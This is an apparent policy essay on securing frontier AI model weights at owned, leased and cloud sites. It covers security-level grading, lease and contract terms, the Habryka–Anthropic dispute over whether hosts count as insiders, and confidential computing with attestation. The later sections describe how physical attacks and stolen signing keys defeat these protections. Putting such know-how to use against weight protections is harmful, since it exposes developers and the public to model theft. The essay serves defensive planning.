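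Suppose two sites hold the same model and face the same attackers. Without the standard's controls, an attack would have a 20 percent chance of success at the first site and a 60 percent chance at the second, which is in a shared building and has a fast link to another campus. The controls required at their level cut both chances by 90 percent, to 2 percent and 6 percent. Both sites meet the same minimum, but an attack on the second is still three times as likely to succeed.

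This is a good argument for considering vulnerability when setting a site's level. If the second site moved up a level, stronger controls might reduce its risk to that of the first. The argument is most persuasive for weaknesses the operator can't remove, such as a shared building, because the operator couldn't bring the site back down a level by improving its practices.

Most weaknesses can be reduced, however, and the purpose of the standard is to reduce them. If vulnerability counted toward a site's level, a site could install guards, drop a level and then dismiss the guards. Levels would also be unstable. If researchers found a serious flaw in a BMC that half the industry uses, every affected site would immediately go up a level and have to add walls and staff checks, then come back down after a software update. Setting a deadline for the update would be cheaper and more useful.

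Moving up a level can also require protection that a site doesn't need. The second site needs a safer link and better separation from its neighbors, but a higher level would probably add requirements for everything else too.

I think the security level should limit the chance that an attack succeeds, and a site's vulnerability should determine the controls it needs to meet that limit. If the limit were 2 percent, the second site would need controls that cut its risk by about 97 percent, instead of 90, before it could hold the model.

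Nobody can measure whether an intelligence agency has a 2 percent chance of success, so a real standard would still have to list controls. It could add controls for exposed features, such as locked cages in a shared hall or encryption on a link between campuses. The foundation's proposal similarly combines the High baseline, which supplies the general requirements, with an overlay for the weaknesses of AI clusters.

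Vulnerability is also useful for setting priorities. An inspector with 50 sites at the same level should visit the weakest first, which officials in the early chemical plant program couldn't do.

### The combined grade for Sites A, B and C

An assessor needs a common scale, here from 1 to 5, to combine the grades for the three sites. The OC4 threat counts as 4. For consequence, Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2, High as 4 and Extreme as 5. The scale skips 3 because High harm could kill people, while Moderate harm involves no deaths. All three sites therefore get 4 for both consequence and threat.

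Suppose the assessor then rates vulnerability, with 5 for the weakest sites. Site A gets 3 because too many researchers can open the checkpoints. Site B gets 4 because it shares a building with other tenants and an attacker could reach its management plane from the developer's office network. Site C gets 2 because the cloud company isolates its management network well. Site C's rating covers only outside attackers, not the cloud company itself.

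The table gives the level under four rules, with the average rounded to the nearest whole number. Under the product rule, a site needs at least 27 points (3 × 3 × 3) for Level 3, 64 for Level 4 and 125 for Level 5.

| Site | Vulnerability | Average of all three | Product of all three | High-water mark of all three | Matrix of consequence and threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.7, Level 4 | 48, Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
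| B | 4 | 4.0, Level 4 | 64, Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| C | 2 | 3.3, Level 3 | 32, Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Averaging the ratings puts Site C one level below the others. Multiplying them lowers Site A too, even though Site A holds all the checkpoints. If Site B improved its vulnerability rating from 4 to 2, both rules would lower the site to Level 3.

The high-water mark avoids this here, but it would put a site with a vulnerability score of 5 at Level 5. The operator would then have to prepare for the world's most capable spies because it had left its management network open to the internet. The matrix leaves vulnerability out. Its drafters decide which level a site should get if it scores 4 for both consequence and threat, and Level 4 is the natural choice.

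All three sites are therefore at Level 4, which requires SL4 protection against theft and controls against tampering with the model. Site A has to restrict access to its checkpoints and delete the ones it no longer needs. Site B has to move its management connection off the office network and secure its racks against the neighbors. Site B is the weakest of the three, so an inspector should go there first.

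## Should leased infrastructure meet the same minimum as owned?

All three sites in the running example are at Level 4, but the developer owns only Site A. A landlord runs the doors, power and cooling at Site B, and a cloud company runs everything at Site C. People who agree on the level can still disagree about what the landlord and the cloud company should have to do. Some want one minimum for every site. Others want leased sites to meet stricter requirements, or want to keep the most dangerous models out of them.

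### The same minimum everywhere

The argument for a single minimum is that the required protection should depend on how much harm a theft would do and who is likely to attempt it. If weights stolen from a leased hall do as much harm as weights stolen from the developer's campus, and the same attackers want them in either place, ownership gives no reason to change the minimum. A lower minimum for leased sites would also defeat itself, because developers would move weights there to save money and thieves would follow.

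The best objection to a shared minimum is that the same controls may protect a leased site less well. A rule that only approved people may enter the hall works at Site A, where the developer hires everyone who needs to go in. At Site B, the landlord's electricians and guards may also need to go in, and the developer can't fire them. Both sites could meet the full standard while Site B remained easier to steal from.

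A supporter can reply that the level sets a required result, and that Site B needs whatever extra locks and escorts achieve it. This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to work out which extra controls Site B needs.

### Less control and less sight

The argument for demanding more of leased sites is that when a control fails, a tenant may be exposed for longer than an owner would be. Someone has to notice the failure and get it repaired, but a tenant sees less of the site than an owner does and often can't order repairs. A leased site therefore has to meet a higher minimum to be as secure as an owned one.

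For example, suppose an alarm on a back door fails at a random time. If the developer owns the building and tests the alarm every week, the failure goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average. If the developer leases the building and relies on a yearly inspection, the failure goes unnoticed for about six months, 52 times as long. The landlord may test the alarm weekly too, but the developer can't tell whether it does.

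Critics can answer that a higher level would provide the wrong protection for this and other weaknesses. Even at Level 5, the developer might not know whether Site B's back-door alarm worked. Owners can also be careless, as with the checkpoints at Site A.

It makes more sense to require the specific things that a tenant lacks. A live feed from the alarm would cut the delay from six months to minutes. The lease could also let the developer test the alarm and repair it at the landlord's expense. Site B would stay at Level 4 and add these controls, just as it would add a locked cage because it shares a building. Requiring extra controls in this way is compatible with a single minimum, because they bring the leased site to the same result as an owned one.

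### Owned sites only at the top

One argument for barring leased sites from Level 5 is that an OC5 attacker has the time and money to bribe or threaten the host's staff, or to plant people among them, and these insiders can reach areas the developer can't monitor. A contract lets the developer sue after a theft but can't recover the weights, so on this view no lease is good enough for the most dangerous models.

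Owning a site doesn't keep outsiders away from it. Contractors pour the concrete, suppliers make the chips, and an agency may provide the guards. A tenant that leases a whole building, brings its own guards and machines, and runs the management plane may have almost as much control as an owner. A ban on leased sites would rule out that arrangement but allow an owned campus run by a contractor.

The ban would also be hard on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both depend on sites that other companies own, and it would favor competitors with their own data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

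The ban is easier to defend if it targets other people's access. At Level 5, a standard could require the developer to have sole use of the building and machines, run the management plane, decide who enters and supervise construction. Anyone could then own the land. Sites B and C would currently fail this test, but a leased site could pass under different terms.

### When the host is better at security

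A large host may protect weights better than their developer could. A $100 million annual security program costs a host with 100 sites $1 million per site, while a developer with one campus would pay the full amount for that campus. A large host may also design its own servers, and it sees attacks on thousands of customers. In the running example, Site C has the best vulnerability rating of the three sites.

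That rating covers only outside attackers, however. Suppose a theft attempt has a 4 percent chance of success at Site A, and an outsider has a 1 percent chance at Site C. Site C is safer overall only if the cloud company's own staff and managers add less than 3 percentage points. The two sides disagree about how much risk these insiders add, which nobody can measure precisely. A developer that trusts its host will think the added risk is close to zero, but one whose host sells a rival model may think it is higher.

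A mistake at a large host can also do more damage, because one flaw in the host's management software might expose all 100 sites. None of this justifies exempting good hosts from the minimum. A host that already exceeds it has little more to do, and a tenant needs some way to tell that host from one that is merely large.

### Federal tenants and their landlords

The US government applies a single standard to owned and leased buildings. The General Services Administration (GSA) leases and manages buildings for many federal agencies, and its *Federal Management Regulation; Physical Security* (2022) applies the Interagency Security Committee's rules to both. The government also does sensitive work in leased space. In December 2022, about 1,228 of GSA's 7,711 leases, or 16 percent, were for space at Level III or above, according to its *Federal Management Regulation Real Estate Acquisition* (2023).

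Tenants have trouble getting what the standard calls for. GAO found in 2010 that the standard did too little about lobbies, stairwells and loading docks, which landlords control. The Interagency Security Committee responded with a guide. *Best Practices for Working with Lessors* (2014) mainly advises tenants to settle security requirements before signing the lease, because a landlord has to provide only what the lease lists. Any later change needs the landlord's consent and will probably cost more. But security staff often lack the time to assess a building before the lease is signed, and the landlord sometimes learns of the requirements only after signing.

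Other tenants' leases may limit the security measures a willing landlord can add. If a private tenant's lease guarantees unrestricted entry for visitors, screening everyone at the front door could breach it. Some tenants can end their leases if the landlord makes certain alterations. The guide's solution is to treat an agency's own suite as the protected facility and control access at its door, while still addressing protection against explosions for the whole building.

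Tenants usually pay for protection through the rent. The committee warns that upgrading an existing building to Level III or IV may push the rent above the top of the market. If the total rent over the lease exceeds the building's value, federal budget rules require the government to set aside all of it at the start, which can stop the deal.

Agencies that share a building vote on security measures, as the Interagency Security Committee's *How to Conduct a Facility Security Committee (FSC)* explains. Each vote counts in proportion to the agency's rentable floor space. A measure needs more than half of the weighted votes to pass, and an abstention counts as a no. In the committee's example, the courts have 50 percent of the space and the FBI has 4 percent, so no measure can pass without the courts' support, even if the FBI is very worried. The security experts who assessed the building have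 no vote unless they rent space there. If a measure passes, every federal tenant must pay its share, including those that voted against it.

The building's owner can still object that an approved measure would interfere with running the building. If the two sides can't agree on an alternative, the tenants record that they accept the risk and raise the matter again when the lease comes up for renewal.

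This would be a poor rule for AI. If Site B took up an eighth of its building, the developer would have 12.5 percent of the vote on who could use the loading dock, even if its model were by far the most dangerous thing there. A better rule would let the developer pay for extra protection unless that protection seriously hindered the neighbors. If the landlord refused a control that Level 4 requires, the developer would have to move the weights out instead of recording the risk and staying.

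### Foreign owners of high-security buildings

A tenant may not know who owns its building. For *Federal Real Property* (2017), GAO checked GSA's 1,406 leases at Level III or above against a commercial property database. It found 25 leases in 20 foreign-owned buildings, with owners based in countries such as Canada, China, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The tenants included six FBI field offices, three Drug Enforcement Administration field offices and GAO itself, which rented space in Seattle from a company based in China. GAO couldn't identify the owner for about a third of the leases. Nine of the 14 tenant agencies it contacted had not known their building was foreign-owned.

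GAO ranked the risk by what the building's owner could do. Passive investors who never enter or manage the building pose the least risk. Owners who bought an existing building pose more, because they may control access and operations. Owners who constructed the building pose the most, because they know its design and could hide something in its structure. In 1985 a Senate committee heard strong evidence that the Soviets had built a surveillance system into the new US embassy that a Soviet firm was constructing in Moscow.

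Not everyone thought foreign ownership mattered. A real estate company told GAO that property managers and building engineers have more access than owners do, and that buying a building may be an expensive way to spy. The FBI had no security concerns about its foreign-owned offices, but the DEA had concerns about its own and wanted independent locksmiths and a security vendor with no ties to the owner. Leases generally let owners enter only with the agency's approval, but owners or their representatives had entered eight of the 11 buildings owned by companies from non-NATO countries, in some cases to inspect them. These visits show that owners get inside, though they aren't evidence of spying. The company's point about managers also applies to AI, where whoever runs the management plane can do more than a distant shareholder, although the owner may choose who runs it.

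GAO recommended that GSA find out who ultimately owns or controls these buildings and tell the tenants. In April 2018, GSA began to require companies offering it large leases to disclose foreign owners and lenders. GAO confirmed this in June and closed its recommendation as implemented. Only ten of the 25 leases GAO had found were above the rent threshold for large leases.

Congress then went further with the *Secure Federal Leases from Espionage and Suspicious Entanglements Act* (2020), which covers leased space at Level III and above. Before signing a lease, a landlord must disclose whether its immediate owner, its highest-level owner or anyone financing the property is foreign, and must update the disclosure every year. The leasing agency must tell the tenant in writing about any foreign owner and discuss security with the tenant. The landlord and its property managers can't enter the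 space without the tenant's prior approval, and the landlord and tenant agree on written procedures for emergencies. The Act exempts the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which has similar powers under another law. GSA's *Immediate and Highest Level Owner for High-Security Leased Space* (2021) put the disclosure and access terms into new leases, extensions and transfers from June 30, 2021.

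The 2023 rule extended disclosure to beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Five foreign investors with 20 percent each would not qualify unless one of them also had substantial control. The Act also leaves out funds with 100 or more investors.

Neither the Act nor GSA's rules forbid foreign ownership, and GSA says the disclosed information won't affect a building's FSL. So the government keeps the same grade for leased space and adds disclosure and access terms to address risks from the landlord. That is close to the strongest argument for demanding more of leased sites. GAO's count dates from 2016, so it shows why Congress acted but not whether the Act worked.

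The rule on financing would be especially useful for AI. At the Lake Mariner site, a developer that checked only who owned the building would not learn who owned the chips or that Broadcom had the right to take over the chip lease.

### Inheriting controls from a cloud company

A developer that rents cloud servers relies on the cloud company's guards, as every other tenant does, because it can't post its own. Security professionals say that the developer "inherits" this control. The cloud company typically also maintains the hardware and keeps tenants' data apart. The developer manages its own accounts, decides who can open the weights and updates the software it installs. They share some duties, such as logging. The cloud company can record who opened a server's case, and the developer can record who opened the weights.

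FedRAMP, the US scheme for authorizing cloud services, gives federal agencies a formal way to apply graded security standards to leased infrastructure. An assessor checks a cloud service against a set of controls for Low, Moderate or High systems, the grades defined in FIPS 199. Once one agency has authorized the service, others can reuse the evidence. Each agency must still handle the controls that the cloud company doesn't provide and accept the remaining risk for its own system.

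Reusing one assessment for many tenants can save a lot of money and time. In a hypothetical case where an assessment costs $3 million and 30 tenants each commission their own, they would spend $90 million in total to learn much the same thing, and would interrupt the cloud company 30 times. The saving grows with the number of tenants, whatever the price of an assessment.

The Defense Department adds its own impact levels for cloud services, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, which run from information cleared for public release to information classified Secret. At Impact Level 6, the host has to keep the infrastructure separate from unclassified systems and use staff with security clearances. The US military lets private companies host Secret information on these terms, which counts against a complete ban on third-party sites. However, a Secret file and the weights of a frontier model may not attract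 the same attackers. Thiergart and colleagues plan to use Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP's High controls, as the starting point for the full SL5 standard.

An AI standard could use inheritance in the same way, so that one assessment of a cloud company's buildings and management plane serves every developer that uses them. But an authorization covers only a defined set of services and equipment, and it may not include chips that the cloud company rents from someone else to run a model. A developer should therefore ask whether the authorization covers the specific machines that will hold its weights, and when those machines were last checked.

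### What the contract has to contain

Developers often have no contract with the company that guards the gate or owns the racks. The host has to pass its security duties on to these companies, and they have to do the same with their own subcontractors. The SL5 draft requires this of suppliers. The developer should also be able to enforce the duties directly, because a bankrupt host won't enforce them.

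The developer should have the right to inspect without notice, test alarms and read the relevant logs in real time. If other tenants don't want a competitor's inspectors in shared areas, an independent inspector could check those areas for everyone.

The host also has to report incidents quickly, but even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't stop a theft in progress. An attacker could copy the hypothetical two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes over a link that carries one gigabyte per second. A report would still let the developer change its keys and look for the same attacker at other sites. But the host can stop the theft only if the contract lets it disconnect the machines before calling the developer, even if customers lose service.

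An AI contract should require notice of a change in ownership or lender early enough for the developer to remove the weights before the deal closes. This should include sales of the landlord's parent company. The federal Act requires disclosure before a lease passes to a new owner, but the lease may not change hands when a parent company is sold, so the agency might not find out until the next yearly update.

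Under the federal guide, landlords submit fingerprints and questionnaires on request for workers who have regularly scheduled access for more than six months. Occasional repair workers are escorted instead. The stricter SL5 draft requires a continuous escort and a log of all activities for every vendor in the protected rooms. At Level 4, a contract could require background checks for all regular workers, however short their assignment, and escorts for everyone else. It should also let the developer exclude a worker without proving misconduct.

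When the contract ends, the host has to delete every copy of the weights, including those on backups, broken drives and machines sent away for repair. Encryption makes this easier if the developer alone holds the keys, because destroying the keys makes stored copies useless. A deletion clause between developer and host doesn't bind a chip supplier that has its own right to take the racks, so the supplier also has to agree in writing not to move or restart them until they have been wiped.

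These terms are worth little if a developer has to keep paying for a site it can't safely use. The contract should define a missed minimum as a serious breach, suspend the developer's payments until the host fixes it, and let the developer leave if that takes too long. Lenders will probably resist, since they count on those payments. The host needs protection too, which is another reason to agree in advance who pays for an upgrade when a model moves up a level.

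### Who owes what at Sites B and C

| Duty | Site B, leased hall | Site C, resale by a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the gate, lobby and loading dock | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Lock and watch the racks | Developer, with the landlord's permission to build a cage | Cloud company |
| Vet staff | Landlord and developer, each for its own staff | Cloud company, including its remote administrators |
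| Isolate the management plane | Developer | Cloud company |
| Limit who can open the weights | Developer | Cloud company, under limits in the contract |
| Detect and report break-ins | Landlord for the building, developer for its hall and machines | Cloud company |
| Give notice of new owners and lenders | Landlord | Cloud company, and any company that rents chips to it |
| Delete the weights at the end | Developer, while the landlord keeps the power on and the racks in place | Cloud company, with proof for the developer |
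| Set the level and announce changes | Developer | Developer |

At Site B, the developer can do what the federal guide suggests and treat its own hall as the protected site. The other three tenants can then keep using the lobby much as before. The loading dock is harder to secure, because someone could tamper with new servers there before they reach the hall. The developer could have its own employees meet each delivery and stay with it until it is behind the locked door. The landlord would have to agree to this in the lease, along with the cage, the live alarm feed and the rules for its electricians.

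The worst weakness at Site B is the management connection through the developer's office network. It doesn't involve the landlord, and the developer has to fix it itself.

Site C has the better vulnerability rating but needs the stricter contract, because the developer's staff can't log in to check the settings or delete the weights themselves. The developer has the most leverage before delivery, when it can withhold the model until the cloud company has signed the terms and produced evidence that its controls work. After delivery, the developer can refuse to send new versions, but the cloud company still has the old one. The cloud company also keeps the logs that would show whether one of its own administrators had copied the weights.

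## When the host itself could take the model

If one of the cloud company's administrators at Site C copied the weights, the developer would depend on the company to notice and report it. If the company's executives ordered the copying, probably nobody would report it. Whether a minimum standard requires any protection against this depends on how its drafters classify the host.

### Insider, supplier or attacker

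If the drafters treat the host as a supplier, the developer reviews its security, usually with questionnaires and audits. A review can show that the host protects well against outsiders, but the developer is still assuming that the host itself is honest. If they treat the host's staff as insiders, the developer relies on background checks, approval by two people, and logs that reveal misuse. If they treat the host as an outside attacker, the developer has to protect the weights from the company that owns the machine, which is much harder.

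The word "insider" is ambiguous too. Many people use it to mean employees, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses it for anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources, including vendors and repair workers. With a hosted model, a technician may be authorized to open a server but not to read what is on it.

For hosted models, a standard could define an insider as anyone with authorized access, physical or remote, to a place or system from which they could reach the weights, or anyone who can give orders to such a person. The definition would apply regardless of who employs them or whether they have permission to open the weights.

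Under this definition, the landlord's electrician at Site B is an insider if his key opens the developer's hall. The cloud company's technicians and executives at Site C are insiders, and so is a repair worker from a company that rents chips to the cloud company. A customer is not an insider, because an account gives access only to the model's answers.

A standard should still distinguish an employee who steals on his own from a host whose management orders the theft. Suppose one administrator in 100 would take a bribe, and copying the weights needs approval from two of them. If they decide independently, both would take a bribe in about one case in 10,000. That calculation doesn't apply when management orders both to approve the copy, and management may also control the guards, the logs and the people who investigate thefts.

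### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard led to a public dispute over these definitions. The company first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same month, Anthropic said the standard should make it "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, and listed the attackers it had in mind.

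| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using unknown flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| Internal employees who pose a "basic" insider risk | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
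| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

A footnote defined a basic insider as someone with no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard covered only basic insiders, who would find theft difficult, so it left out the people best placed to steal the weights.

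The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger from biological and chemical weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal the model to affect the risk much.

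The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them all of that employee's access. The temporary access that Anthropic planned in 2024 would leave hackers fewer useful accounts, but everyone who could request it would still count as a sophisticated insider.

A clause in version 2.2 also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Anthropic could not use a weaker standard for a model just because it ran in Amazon's cloud. But the clause did not require any particular controls, and it did not specify whether the host itself counted as an attacker.

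### Habryka's complaint

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. His argument had four steps:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
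2. Those companies offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The fourth step is the hardest for an outsider to verify. He pointed to a paper Anthropic had published on protecting models in data centers. Most of its recommendations were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet follow them all. The paper is reasonable indirect evidence, but he did not know what protections Anthropic had privately arranged with its hosts.

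Habryka guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. An attempt could also fail. If the yearly chance stayed at 6 percent for five years, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 percent.

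He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious. His main concern was whether the policy meant what it appeared to mean.

### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

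Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more directly that this threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought stopping most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain the threat from them.

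The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a host's executives. But Karnofsky's position depends on counting some of the host's people as insiders, whereas Habryka thought the word covered only Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors as well.

A third possible meaning came up in the discussion. The footnote defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can get to the servers. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently.

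The table applies the three readings to people who might steal the weights on behalf of a cloud company. "Yes" means the ASL-3 standard had to protect against that person.

| Thief | Insiders work for Anthropic | Insiders may access the weights | Insiders may access the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher with access to the weights | No | No | No |
| Cloud engineer with permission to load the weights | Yes | No | No |
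| Cloud technician who only replaces broken servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacker whom the cloud company hires from outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of excluded people varies just as much. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed and said that insiders at Anthropic probably outnumbered those outside it.

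Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and its explanation of the change also refers to employees. In Karnofsky's favor, the definition depends on access and doesn't mention an employer, and CISA uses "insider" about as broadly as he does. A commenter who searched RAND's 2024 report on weight security found that it almost always used the term to mean employees, though one passage gave employees only as an example.

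Anthropic could also have argued that the three companies were among the roughly ten excluded groups with state-level resources. Habryka rejected this because a host wouldn't need to develop a new attack and because including companies like Amazon and Google would make it hard to keep the list to ten. He may have dismissed it too quickly, since Anthropic defined those groups by their capabilities, and large technology companies employ some of the world's best security researchers.

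Karnofsky's view of the danger is reasonable for weapons that a terrorist might make, because a cloud company that stole Claude to improve its own models would have no reason to give it to terrorists. His view is much weaker for a model that can automate AI research, because a large technology company has the chips and staff to use one. A lone technician who steals a model to sell it might also sell it to anyone, including terrorists.

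They never agreed on how hard the theft would be. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but had no authorized access to the weights would find the weights quite difficult to copy, though he wasn't confident. Another commenter cited the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that its staff can't read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. A skeptic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

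NCC Group's review is good evidence that the model is protected from a lone administrator working remotely, but weaker evidence that it is protected from a company whose executives are willing to alter the hardware or replace the system.

### What the current policy covers

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major cloud companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy, and version 3.4, from July 2026, doesn't define an insider or include a clause on third-party environments.

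Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which actors the argument should cover. For models that could help make known weapons, it recommends that the argument cover individuals and relatively small teams. That probably includes a technician who sells the weights to terrorists, but probably not a theft ordered by a host's executives.

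For models that automate research, the recommendations cover "employees and other insiders" with the highest levels of access. "Other insiders" could include a host's staff, but the controls Anthropic suggests apply to employees and contractors.

Another exception in the recommendations for these models may be more important. Anthropic says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime don't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic were both under such a regime, Anthropic might not have to protect its weights from Google's management. Whoever judges whether a regime is credible would therefore also decide which hosts count as attackers. A regime might discourage Google from stealing or misusing a model, but a Google technician could still accept a bribe to steal one.

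Anthropic has been reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can access its weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Mathur reports that Anthropic's restricted clusters are also meant to make theft by hackers harder. These measures help against hackers and Anthropic's own staff. But a host that controls the hardware may not need an account to access the weights, and it can physically change the network.

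### How a tenant could keep the keys

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit over a network. But a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and somebody who controls the server might then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting them only in hardware that the host's software can't read.

At Site C, the process could work like this:

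1. **The developer keeps the key.** It encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud company and stores the key on equipment that it controls somewhere else.
2. **The server measures its software as it starts.** Before each program runs, the server computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program. This is measured start-up.
3. **The hardware sets up a protected area.** The main processor creates a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and encrypts its memory so that the host's own system software can't read it. The AI chip, or accelerator, switches to a mode that blocks outside access to its memory.
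4. **The server proves what it is running.** The developer sends it a random number. The hardware returns a report with that number, the fingerprints, and a new public key whose private half stays in the protected area. It signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This proof is called attestation.
5. **The developer checks the proof.** It verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software, and makes sure that the chip's firmware is up to date. The random number shows that the cloud company isn't reusing an old report.
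6. **The developer releases the key.** It encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the report, so only that protected area can open it.
7. **The accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model.** The weights travel to it in encrypted form, and it decrypts them inside the chip package. It encrypts its results before sending them back.

If somebody at the cloud company installs a modified program that copies the weights, the program's fingerprint won't match and the developer won't release the key. The company can still copy the encrypted file, but it can't decrypt it without the key.

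Attestation proves only which program is running. If the approved program has a bug that leaks the weights, the fingerprint will still match, so the developer has good reason to keep the program that handles decrypted weights small and to check it thoroughly.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, developed these ideas in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper Habryka cited. They wanted to protect both the developer's weights and the customers' data. The paper also considers the case where an accelerator has no protected mode of its own, and a protected virtual machine on the main processor can control all access to it. This keeps out the host's software, but somebody who opens the server may find unencrypted data passing between the two chips.

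Where the developer keeps the key matters as much as the encryption. If the developer stores it in the cloud company's key service, it has to trust the cloud company again. If the developer stores it on its own equipment, a broken connection could stop new servers from starting, so it probably needs key servers in several places. Withholding the key doesn't erase weights that a server has already decrypted, so a developer that wants to cut off a host must also be able to shut down those servers.

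To use this method at Site C, the cloud company would have to accept the developer's program, or at least let the developer approve every update. It could still sell access and bill its customers.

### Where the hardware falls short

On NVIDIA's current accelerators, the protected mode works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. That virtual machine typically handles the weights before the accelerator does, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may get the weights without attacking the accelerator.

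In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeated protections in Intel or AMD server processors. Each required physical tampering with the server, using equipment that cost from about $50 to about $1,000. TEE.fail also worked on newer servers and extracted keys for signing attestation reports. These keys could be used to make an unprotected machine look protected, including one with an NVIDIA accelerator. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks.

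That answer is reasonable for a bank that worries about hackers in another country, but it is much less reassuring when the possible thief is the host. The host's technicians open servers every day as part of their job, whereas a burglar would have to get into the building and work on a server unnoticed.

Stolen signing keys are especially dangerous because the thief can use them away from the original server. The developer can limit the danger by releasing weights only to listed chips whose locations its own staff have seen. This blocks a fake machine using a key from an unlisted chip, but not one using a key from a listed chip.

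A host can exploit some flaws without opening the server. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity center, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a host in control of a server's system software interfere with protected virtual machines. AMD released updates to fix it, and a developer can require them before it releases a key. Fixing some of the physical weaknesses, however, may require replacing hardware.

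The developer also has to trust the company that made the chip. When Google runs Claude on its own TPUs, Google is both the host and the chip's designer. A proof that relies on Google's signature can help catch a dishonest Google employee, but it offers little assurance if Google's management is dishonest. Independent reviewers could inspect the design and the signing process, and a separate company could hold some of the signing keys.

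Confidential computing therefore works best against a host's remote administrators and against hackers who have taken over its management plane. It is much weaker against someone who can take a server to a laboratory.

### Law, reputation and locked cages

A host's executives have good reasons not to steal a customer's model. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. One critic told Habryka that such a theft would permanently damage Microsoft, and that the chance Microsoft had a team for stealing from US customers was about zero. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit crimes under pressure, as Volkswagen's did when the company cheated on emissions tests.

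He also described a hypothetical situation in which theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of a company's value depends on having the best model, stealing the weights raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and its chance of getting caught is 10 percent. Its expected gain is

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 percent of its value.

If the host has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, its expected cost is 10 percent of what it would lose. The theft pays only if that loss is less than 30 percent of the host's value, since 10 percent of 30 percent is 3 percent, which equals the gain. If the chance of getting caught rises to 50 percent, the theft pays only if the loss is less than 6 percent of the host's value.

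The example leaves out prison, and executives don't make every decision this way, but it shows why detection matters. A host that copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. The host doesn't have to sell the model, since it can study the weights or use the model privately to help train its own. Logs sent straight to the developer make the law a stronger deterrent, provided the host can't fake them.

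A cloud company can also keep the people who run its servers apart from the people who build its own models, and forbid them to share customers' information. This should prevent many casual leaks, and a conspiracy would need more people and carry more risk, but it won't stop an executive in charge of both groups.

Keeping the servers in a locked cage addresses the physical weakness of confidential computing. The developer holds the keys, watches the cage with its own cameras, and sends an escort whenever a technician goes in. It destroys broken parts that have held weights before they leave the cage. The host could still break in, but the developer would probably see it happen and could shut down the servers.

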